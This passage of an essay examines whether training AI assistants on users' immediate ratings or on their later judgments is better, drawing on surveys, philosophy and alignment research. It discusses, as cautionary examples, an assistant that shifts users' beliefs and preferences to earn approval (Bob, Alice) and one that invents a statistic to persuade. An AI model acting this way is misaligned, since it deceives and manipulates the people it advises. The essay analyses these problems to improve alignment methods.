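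The clarity ratings seem to show a stronger change than their *p*-value of 0.068 suggests. They fell 29 times and never rose, which would be extremely unlikely if each change were an independent coin toss. The paper doesn't explain how the test handled repeated ratings by the same person. However, a common version of this test gives 0.068 when only four results differ from zero and all four point the same way, so the researchers may have compared one figure per participant, which would have been sensible.

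Several ratings by one person give less information than the same number of ratings by different people, because a sceptical user may lower most of her ratings and an easy-going one may lower none. If any two rating changes by the same participant had a correlation of 0.3, and everyone contributed equally, the 71 pairs would contain about as much information as 21 pairs from 21 different people. Following the same eight people for a year would give a more precise estimate of their opinions but would do little to show how other users' opinions change.

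The mix of topics also makes it hard to generalise. Homework accounted for 69% of the captured events and travel for 5.8%, while relationships and careers were among the rarer categories, so BITE collected very little about questions like Ruth's. Two days is long enough to find out that a homework answer was wrong, but not to learn the consequences of most career advice.

Random variation should produce about as many rises as falls, so something else probably lowered these ratings. Participants may have learned more about the replies by using them. They may also have become more critical because BITE kept prompting them to reconsider, or because the researchers paid bonuses for thoughtful written answers. The study had no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

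The published results omit ratings of helpfulness, the first question in the window and the one most similar to a thumbs-up rating. They also omit the correlation between first and second ratings. The study therefore shows that opinions of ordinary chats can change within two days, but not how well the first opinion predicts the second.

### Participants' reasons

Some participants revised their opinions after trying the advice. One woman followed a chatbot's recipe that had seemed useful when she read it. She needed help from YouTube with the confusing parts, and the meal turned out smaller than she expected. Experiences like this could explain why clarity ratings fell, since people may notice gaps in instructions only when they try to follow them. But the recipe was not among the chats she rated through BITE, so it doesn't account for any of the changes in the table.

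Other participants checked the advice elsewhere. An estate agent trusted ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and emailed it to her colleagues. One told her the policy no longer applied, and she revised her rating after confirming this. The reply was already wrong when she first rated it, so she was mistaken about a fact, and her revision wasn't due to bad luck or hindsight. The shoppers who believed a chatbot's false claims about televisions made the same kind of mistake.

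Checking could also raise a rating. After discussing a school project with a chatbot, a teaching assistant read several papers and then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy. He said that having more time had let him reflect on the reply's accuracy, and his browsing records showed what he had read in between. Without those records, researchers would have had only his own account of why he changed his mind.

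The estate agent also said it was hard to reflect when she went back and forth with a chatbot. A long discussion may contain several suggestions, some of which the user rejects or changes, so the user may not know which to rate.

These reasons mostly involve new information, which fits misprediction better than present bias. The closest case to present bias was the woman with the recipe, who concluded that she shouldn't take overly affirming feedback too seriously. But people rarely want comfort when they ask for homework help, so there were few chances to observe present bias in this study.

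### Acted-on advice in Claude conversations

Anthropic can sometimes learn what users did when they return to a conversation and mention it. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or script their personal actions. All three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The classifier also identified cases in which users appeared to have adopted the beliefs or acted on the judgments or scripts. In these cases, the share of thumbs-up ratings was below average for value judgments and scripted actions, but above average for false beliefs.

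The two sets of ratings come from different conversations, and nobody asked the same users to rate the same advice before and after acting. The ratings therefore don't show that users changed their minds, though Anthropic's summary of the research could give that impression by saying the pattern "reversed". The lower ratings are also partly a product of the method. The classifier counted expressions of regret as evidence that someone had acted against their values, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the evidence could be signs that the user had accepted or acted on them. People who still hold a false belief have no reason to rate the reply badly, which is a problem for using endorsement as a standard.

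### Surveys of harm from AI advice

Surveys can reach people who have stopped using a chatbot and whom its maker would otherwise not hear from. Some surveys ask only for opinions about other people's chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that 39% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, the figures were 49% and 23%. These answers don't show whether any respondent had received bad advice.

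Between October and December 2025, the West Health–Gallup survey asked 5,660 US adults about their own experience with AI. Gallup drew them from a panel that it recruits by random selection. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that a quarter of Americans had used AI for health information or advice.

West Health-Gallup asked respondents whether an AI tool had ever recommended health information or advice "that you thought was unsafe". *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* reports that 11% said yes, 68% said no and 20% were not sure. This measures how many people thought AI had given them unsafe advice, rightly or wrongly. The yes answers would include people who rejected a dangerous suggestion and came to no harm, but not people who followed one and never connected it with their illness.

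Another question, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked whether advice from AI had led people not to see a healthcare provider they otherwise would have seen. Of those who had recently used AI for health advice, 14% said yes. This is closer to a measure of advice-following than of harm, because some of the missed visits may have been unnecessary.

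In the same survey, 19% said that AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary medical test or procedure, and a single decision could count towards both figures. For example, if a chatbot persuades a man that his back pain will pass, he could report both that he skipped a visit and that he avoided an unnecessary scan. Whether he was right to stay at home depends on what happens to his back, possibly after he completes the survey.

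West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) estimates that about 14 million Americans skipped a visit because of AI advice. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate that about 66 million have ever used AI for health advice. Even if all 66 million had used it in the past month, 14% of them would be only about 9 million.

West Health-Gallup also asked people how helpful they had found AI's health advice over the past 30 days. *Helpfulness of AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists four possible answers, from "very helpful" to "not helpful at all". This is the survey's nearest equivalent to retrospective endorsement, but respondents give a single judgment of a whole month's advice. Some might be judging a suggestion they followed four weeks ago, and others something they read that morning.

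Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reports the Canadian Medical Association's finding, from a Canadian survey, that people who followed AI health advice were five times more likely to experience harm than people who didn't. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) makes it clearer that respondents reported the harm themselves and attributed it to the advice.

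This comparison almost inevitably produces a large ratio, because advice is unlikely to harm the health of people who ignore it. The ratio also doesn't measure how common harm was, since harm rates of 1% and 5% would give the same ratio as rates of 10% and 50%.

In a one-off poll for the British price-comparison service Uswitch in July 2026, Opinium asked 837 UK adults who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, and Uswitch announced that wrong advice from chatbots had harmed more than five million people in Britain. Among those who reported a problem, 30% mentioned embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship.

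The poll didn't record how people rated the advice when they got it, so it can't show whether they liked it before it caused them trouble. It also has no comparison group, and many people would probably have said yes if Opinium had asked the same question about advice from friends. Nobody verified that the advice was wrong or that it caused the problem. If Ruth blamed the assistant for losing her project, the poll would count her as harmed by the assistant's advice, even though the manager's budget may have been the cause.

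The word "ever" also makes the 23% hard to interpret. If each piece of advice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a real problem, about 23% of people who had asked for advice 260 times would have had at least one. If everyone had asked only ten times, the same percentage would imply a risk of about 1 in 40 per piece of advice. To distinguish these possibilities, pollsters would need to ask people how many times they had sought advice.

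Neither Gallup's question about unsafe advice nor Opinium's question about problems measures regret. Gallup is well placed to measure it because it could question the same panel members on the day they receive AI advice and again a month later.

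## Which judgment should count

Suppose Gallup had questioned the same people on both dates, and a fifth of them had changed their minds about the advice. Gallup would know how often the two judgments disagree, but not which one a developer should train an assistant to satisfy.

The obvious reason to prefer Ruth's later judgment is that she has seen the result by then and knows how it feels. She is also no longer angry, so she won't favor a reply just because it soothed her.

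Researchers can partly correct for outcome bias, but changes in Ruth herself are harder to correct for. She may care about different things than she did on Monday, or she may have got used to a bad result. The assistant may even have talked her into the values she now uses to judge its advice. Her later judgment would then differ from her earlier one without being wiser.

### Foreseeing that you will be glad

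People often decide what to do by predicting that they will be glad they did it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this works. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. That seems sensible. But a girl of fourteen who has decided to have a baby could argue in the same way:

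1. If she conceives now, she will later prefer to have done so, because she will love her child.
2. That preference will be reasonable, and she will be no worse informed when she holds it than she is now.
3. If someone can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something, and will be no worse a judge by then, she should prefer it already.
4. Therefore, she should prefer to conceive now.

Harman accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because a preference can be reasonable after a choice without having been reasonable before it. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child. She can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still prefer that she had him. The girl has no child to love yet, so she has no such reason to weigh against the education she would probably lose.

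The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Harman argues that she can still choose wrongly, since she can already see that one choice is much worse for her. Harman also argues that people shouldn't pick whichever option would make them gladder. In one example, a mother of four is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She would be intensely glad if she had the child but only mildly glad if she didn't, because people feel less strongly about having been prudent than about a child they love.

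Harman still thinks foreseen gladness is usually good evidence. She would be glad to have worked on her paper because working was the better choice. The evidence fails when the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) thinks this concedes too much. If the alternative to the paper had been an evening with an old friend, Harman might have been glad whichever she chose, although neither choice would have changed whom she loved. Howard concludes that gladness about one option is no reason to choose it until we know how the person would have felt about the others.

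### Two careers

Career advice often has this problem. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant whether to aim for management or retrain as a teacher, and ten years in either job would change what she values. The table gives invented scores out of 10.

| Who is judging | Teaching | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Ruth now | 5 | 7 |
| Ruth after ten years of teaching | 8 | 4 |
| Ruth after ten years of management | 3 | 9 |

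Whichever career the assistant recommends, Ruth will eventually endorse the advice by a wide margin, so a follow-up survey would count either recommendation as a success. A developer could still use the survey to identify a third career that Ruth would hate, but not to rank these two. The manager's 9 is higher than the teacher's 8, but Harman's mother of four shows why a stronger feeling doesn't always indicate a better choice.

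The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value each option. The future self who scores an option is the one that option would produce, so Ruth the teacher scores teaching and Ruth the manager scores management. Ruth's past self might deserve some weight because she spent years saving for a teaching course.

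With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.4 for the future, teaching scores 6.5 and management 7.3. If the past and present each get 0.3 instead, teaching scores 7.1 and management 6.3. The method makes Ruth decide openly how much each self matters, but someone still has to choose the weights. It also assumes that an 8 means the same to the teacher as to the manager. If the assistant could make her easier to please, doing so would raise the score of whatever it recommended, unless she gave that future self less weight.

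### As judged by themselves, but when?

Economists and lawyers faced the same difficulty with nudges, ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any, such as reminders and automatic enrolment. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in 2008 that many nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of this phrase. One applies widely but does little to rule out paternalism, while the other respects what people want but covers far fewer cases.

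Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replies that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism about means. He also asks whether the standard refers to people's judgments before the nudge or after it. Often the answer makes no difference. A man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his pills wants text reminders before he gets them and is glad of them afterwards. A smoker who has been trying to quit may be glad that gruesome pictures on the packet finally made him quit.

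Present bias about advice fits this pattern. Ruth favours the candid reply both on Sunday and three weeks later, which is a good reason to trust those judgments over a thumbs-up given in between. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control issue. That suggests such cases are common, although someone who admits to overeating may not want an assistant to overrule her.

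The standard works less well when people have no settled preference beforehand. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines it if his doctor recommends against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Either way, he agrees that he is better off. His judgment can be used to rule out treatments he would resent, but not to choose between these two options. Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when they make an active choice. A developer could do something similar by studying people who chose between teaching and management after reading accurate accounts of both, though the majority's choice might still be wrong for Ruth.

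### When the assistant can change the judge

Unlike a doctor who steers Thomas, an AI system that steers him might have been trained with rewards for his approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model in which each action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", meaning the beliefs, moods and preferences she uses to evaluate things. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times.

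In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would currently score the first one at −100, but once converted he would score each further one at +100. Whether the system should convert him depends on whether it should go by his current scores or the ones he would give after converting.

| Whose judgment the system serves | What it does |
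|---|---|
| Bob at each step, as he is then | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob at the end, judging everything that happened | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every Bob he could become, none of whom may prefer having no AI | Does nothing |

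Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. They also point out that we can't tell which influence is wrong from the scores alone. Bob could give the same scores during a good education, for example if the system showed him difficult novels instead and he hated the first but loved the rest.

They class ordinary RLHF as close to serving the final Bob, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it has already had a chance to persuade or flatter them. Ruth's thumbs-up also comes after the reply, though before the talk, so the assistant has already influenced her judgment. A developer who prefers the thumbs-up to the later survey therefore doesn't get an opinion independent of the assistant. During the three weeks before the survey, that influence may fade, or the assistant may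 add to it.

### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make retrospective endorsement a formal requirement. They consider the whole course of a person's dealings with an AI system, including what happened to her and how her beliefs and preferences changed. Call this course τ and her preferences at the end θ. Their reflective-endorsement constraint is

*D*(τ, θ) ≤ ε,

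where *D* is how dissatisfied she is with τ when she judges it by θ, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule tolerates. *D* is high if she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. An assistant that talked Ruth into a disastrous resignation would break the rule if she ended up wishing it had told her to wait.

Both of Ruth's careers would satisfy it, because whichever one she chose, she would not later want to swap. The answer also depends on when the period ends. During her first winter in a classroom, Ruth might regret becoming a teacher, but ten years later she might endorse the choice. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and mention judging over a longer window as an alternative.

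The more serious objection is that the assistant may have shaped θ. Under the rule alone, converting Bob would be acceptable, since he ends up delighted. Kanwal and Tran therefore add constraints, two of which bear directly on this problem. One requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. This would rule out converting Bob with false claims, but not encouraging Ruth to care more about status, which involves no factual error.

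The other limits how far the system may move a person's preferences away from what they would have been under some baseline, such as a human tutor. Suppose the importance Ruth gives to status would stay at 5 out of 10 for three months with an ordinary careers adviser, but would rise to 5.5, 6 and then 6.5 in successive months with the assistant. The monthly differences are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3. If the limit for the whole period is 2, the assistant has exceeded it. A separate limit applies to the difference at any one time.

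These limits only partly answer the objection. Someone has to choose the baseline and the size of the limit, and a small push within the limit could still decide a close choice between careers. A limit on distance also applies equally to good and bad influence, so it could stop an assistant from helping someone overcome a prejudice. Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a sketch and leave open how to measure *D* or a person's preferences.

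### Reflection before acting

People can also reflect before they act, when they can still change the decision. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps people work out what they value before it learns from their judgments. A person looks at examples of an AI agent's behaviour and criticises them. A language model then suggests which features she seems to be judging by and which others she might consider, and she explains whether they matter to her. A second model uses the conversation to predict how she would judge new examples.

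Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behaviour by an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards, and nine used it to decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It predicted their judgments 9–12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflective conversation. Participants gave these judgments straight after the conversation, so the gain shows that reflection made their immediate judgments easier to predict, but not that participants would stand by them a month later. The conversation may also have suggested standards that participants then adopted, which would make their judgments more predictable without making them wiser.

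For personal advice, reflection and hindsight correct different mistakes. Before the talk, an assistant could ask Ruth whether she most wants an apology, credit for the analysis or a tolerable working relationship. That might stop her from rating a plan highly because it promises revenge. The result of the talk can't bias her answer, because the talk hasn't happened yet. But she couldn't have learned about the manager's budget by reflecting on Monday, and she might not have predicted how long she would stay upset.

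A researcher could use both by recording Ruth's aims before the talk and later asking her how well the advice served those aims, given what she now knows. This would prevent her from quietly changing the standard to suit the result. But it would also hold her to her old aims even if she had good reason to change them, much as a system that serves Bob as he was at the start can keep him a believer. The researcher should therefore also ask whether her aims have changed and why.

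### When a judgment deserves authority

These arguments suggest three conditions for letting one judgment overrule another: the user is informed, the advice didn't produce the judgment, and the judgment distinguishes between the alternatives. Each condition needs some qualification.

People can judge later without being better informed. The shoppers who found out that a chatbot had misled them about a television were right to overrule their first ratings, even though only a minute had passed. Users who still approve of a chatbot after it has led them into false beliefs are not informed, however long they have had to think. Harman gives a similar example of an explorer who will come home delighted because misleading evidence has convinced her that she made an important discovery. Ruth is partly informed. She knows how the talk went but will never know how waiting would have gone, so her later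 judgment deserves more weight about the talk itself than about whether it was the best option.

The condition that the advice didn't produce the judgment is too strict if it rules out every change of mind that advice causes. In another of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan enjoys phoning friends while he drives, until vivid warnings make him stop. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings produced this judgment, but it is still a good one because he can point to a danger that exists whether or not anyone warned him.

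Howard draws a similar distinction when she discusses a case from the philosopher John Rawls. A psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs and also makes her approve of the treatment. Her approval can't justify what the psychiatrist did if it is simply another effect of the treatment, but it might if she has developed values that she can defend on other grounds. A better version of the condition therefore requires the user to have reasons for her judgment beyond the fact that the advice changed her. Ruth has such a reason if she says that management suits her because she has trained six analysts and enjoyed it, but probably not if she can only repeat the assistant's phrases about her natural authority.

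Advice can also shape a judgment by closing off the alternatives. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. He may sincerely value his career, or he may have made the best of the only one left to him. Philosophers call the second kind of preference adaptive. If Ruth resigns on the assistant's advice and can't return, her later approval deserves similar suspicion, especially since the students who couldn't swap their photographs grew fonder of them.

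A judgment that meets both of these conditions may still not show which choice was better. Ruth could be a well-informed teacher with excellent reasons for loving her job, and still have loved management just as much. Howard's test is whether a person would reasonably be glad of one choice and reasonably regret the other. Harman is less sure that this is enough, because an experience might give someone a reasonable aversion to a choice that was right. Nobody can live through both options, so researchers would have to assign different advice at random and compare the groups. If people advised to have the talk are mostly glad and people advised to wait mostly wish they had been told otherwise, endorsement favours the talk. If both groups are equally pleased, the developer needs other evidence, such as the participants' health, their income or whether they kept their jobs.

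### Approving of the result and of the influence

A person can be glad of a result without approving of how it came about. Howard describes a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can welcome the money and still think the decision was indefensible. Similarly, suppose an assistant had persuaded Ruth to have the talk by telling her that 90% of such talks succeed, a figure it made up, and the talk had gone well. She might be delighted that she had the talk but furious when she learned about the figure. A survey that asked only whether she was glad of the advice would record a success, and training on her answer would reward the assistant for making up the figure.

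Researchers could first ask a user whether she is glad she followed the advice, then tell her how the assistant persuaded her and ask whether she minds. Honest persuasion should usually pass this test. Sunstein describes a student who wants to drink less and does so after her university tells her, accurately, that four in five students drink twice a month or less. She has no obvious reason to object when she learns why the university told her.

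Asking afterwards isn't always enough, because an assistant's influence can change what users think of that influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health because it has learned that this satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is content and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start. Developers therefore also need to ask users in advance which methods they would accept. Ruth could say on Sunday that the assistant may argue with her and remind her of her aims, but may not flatter her or exaggerate the odds.
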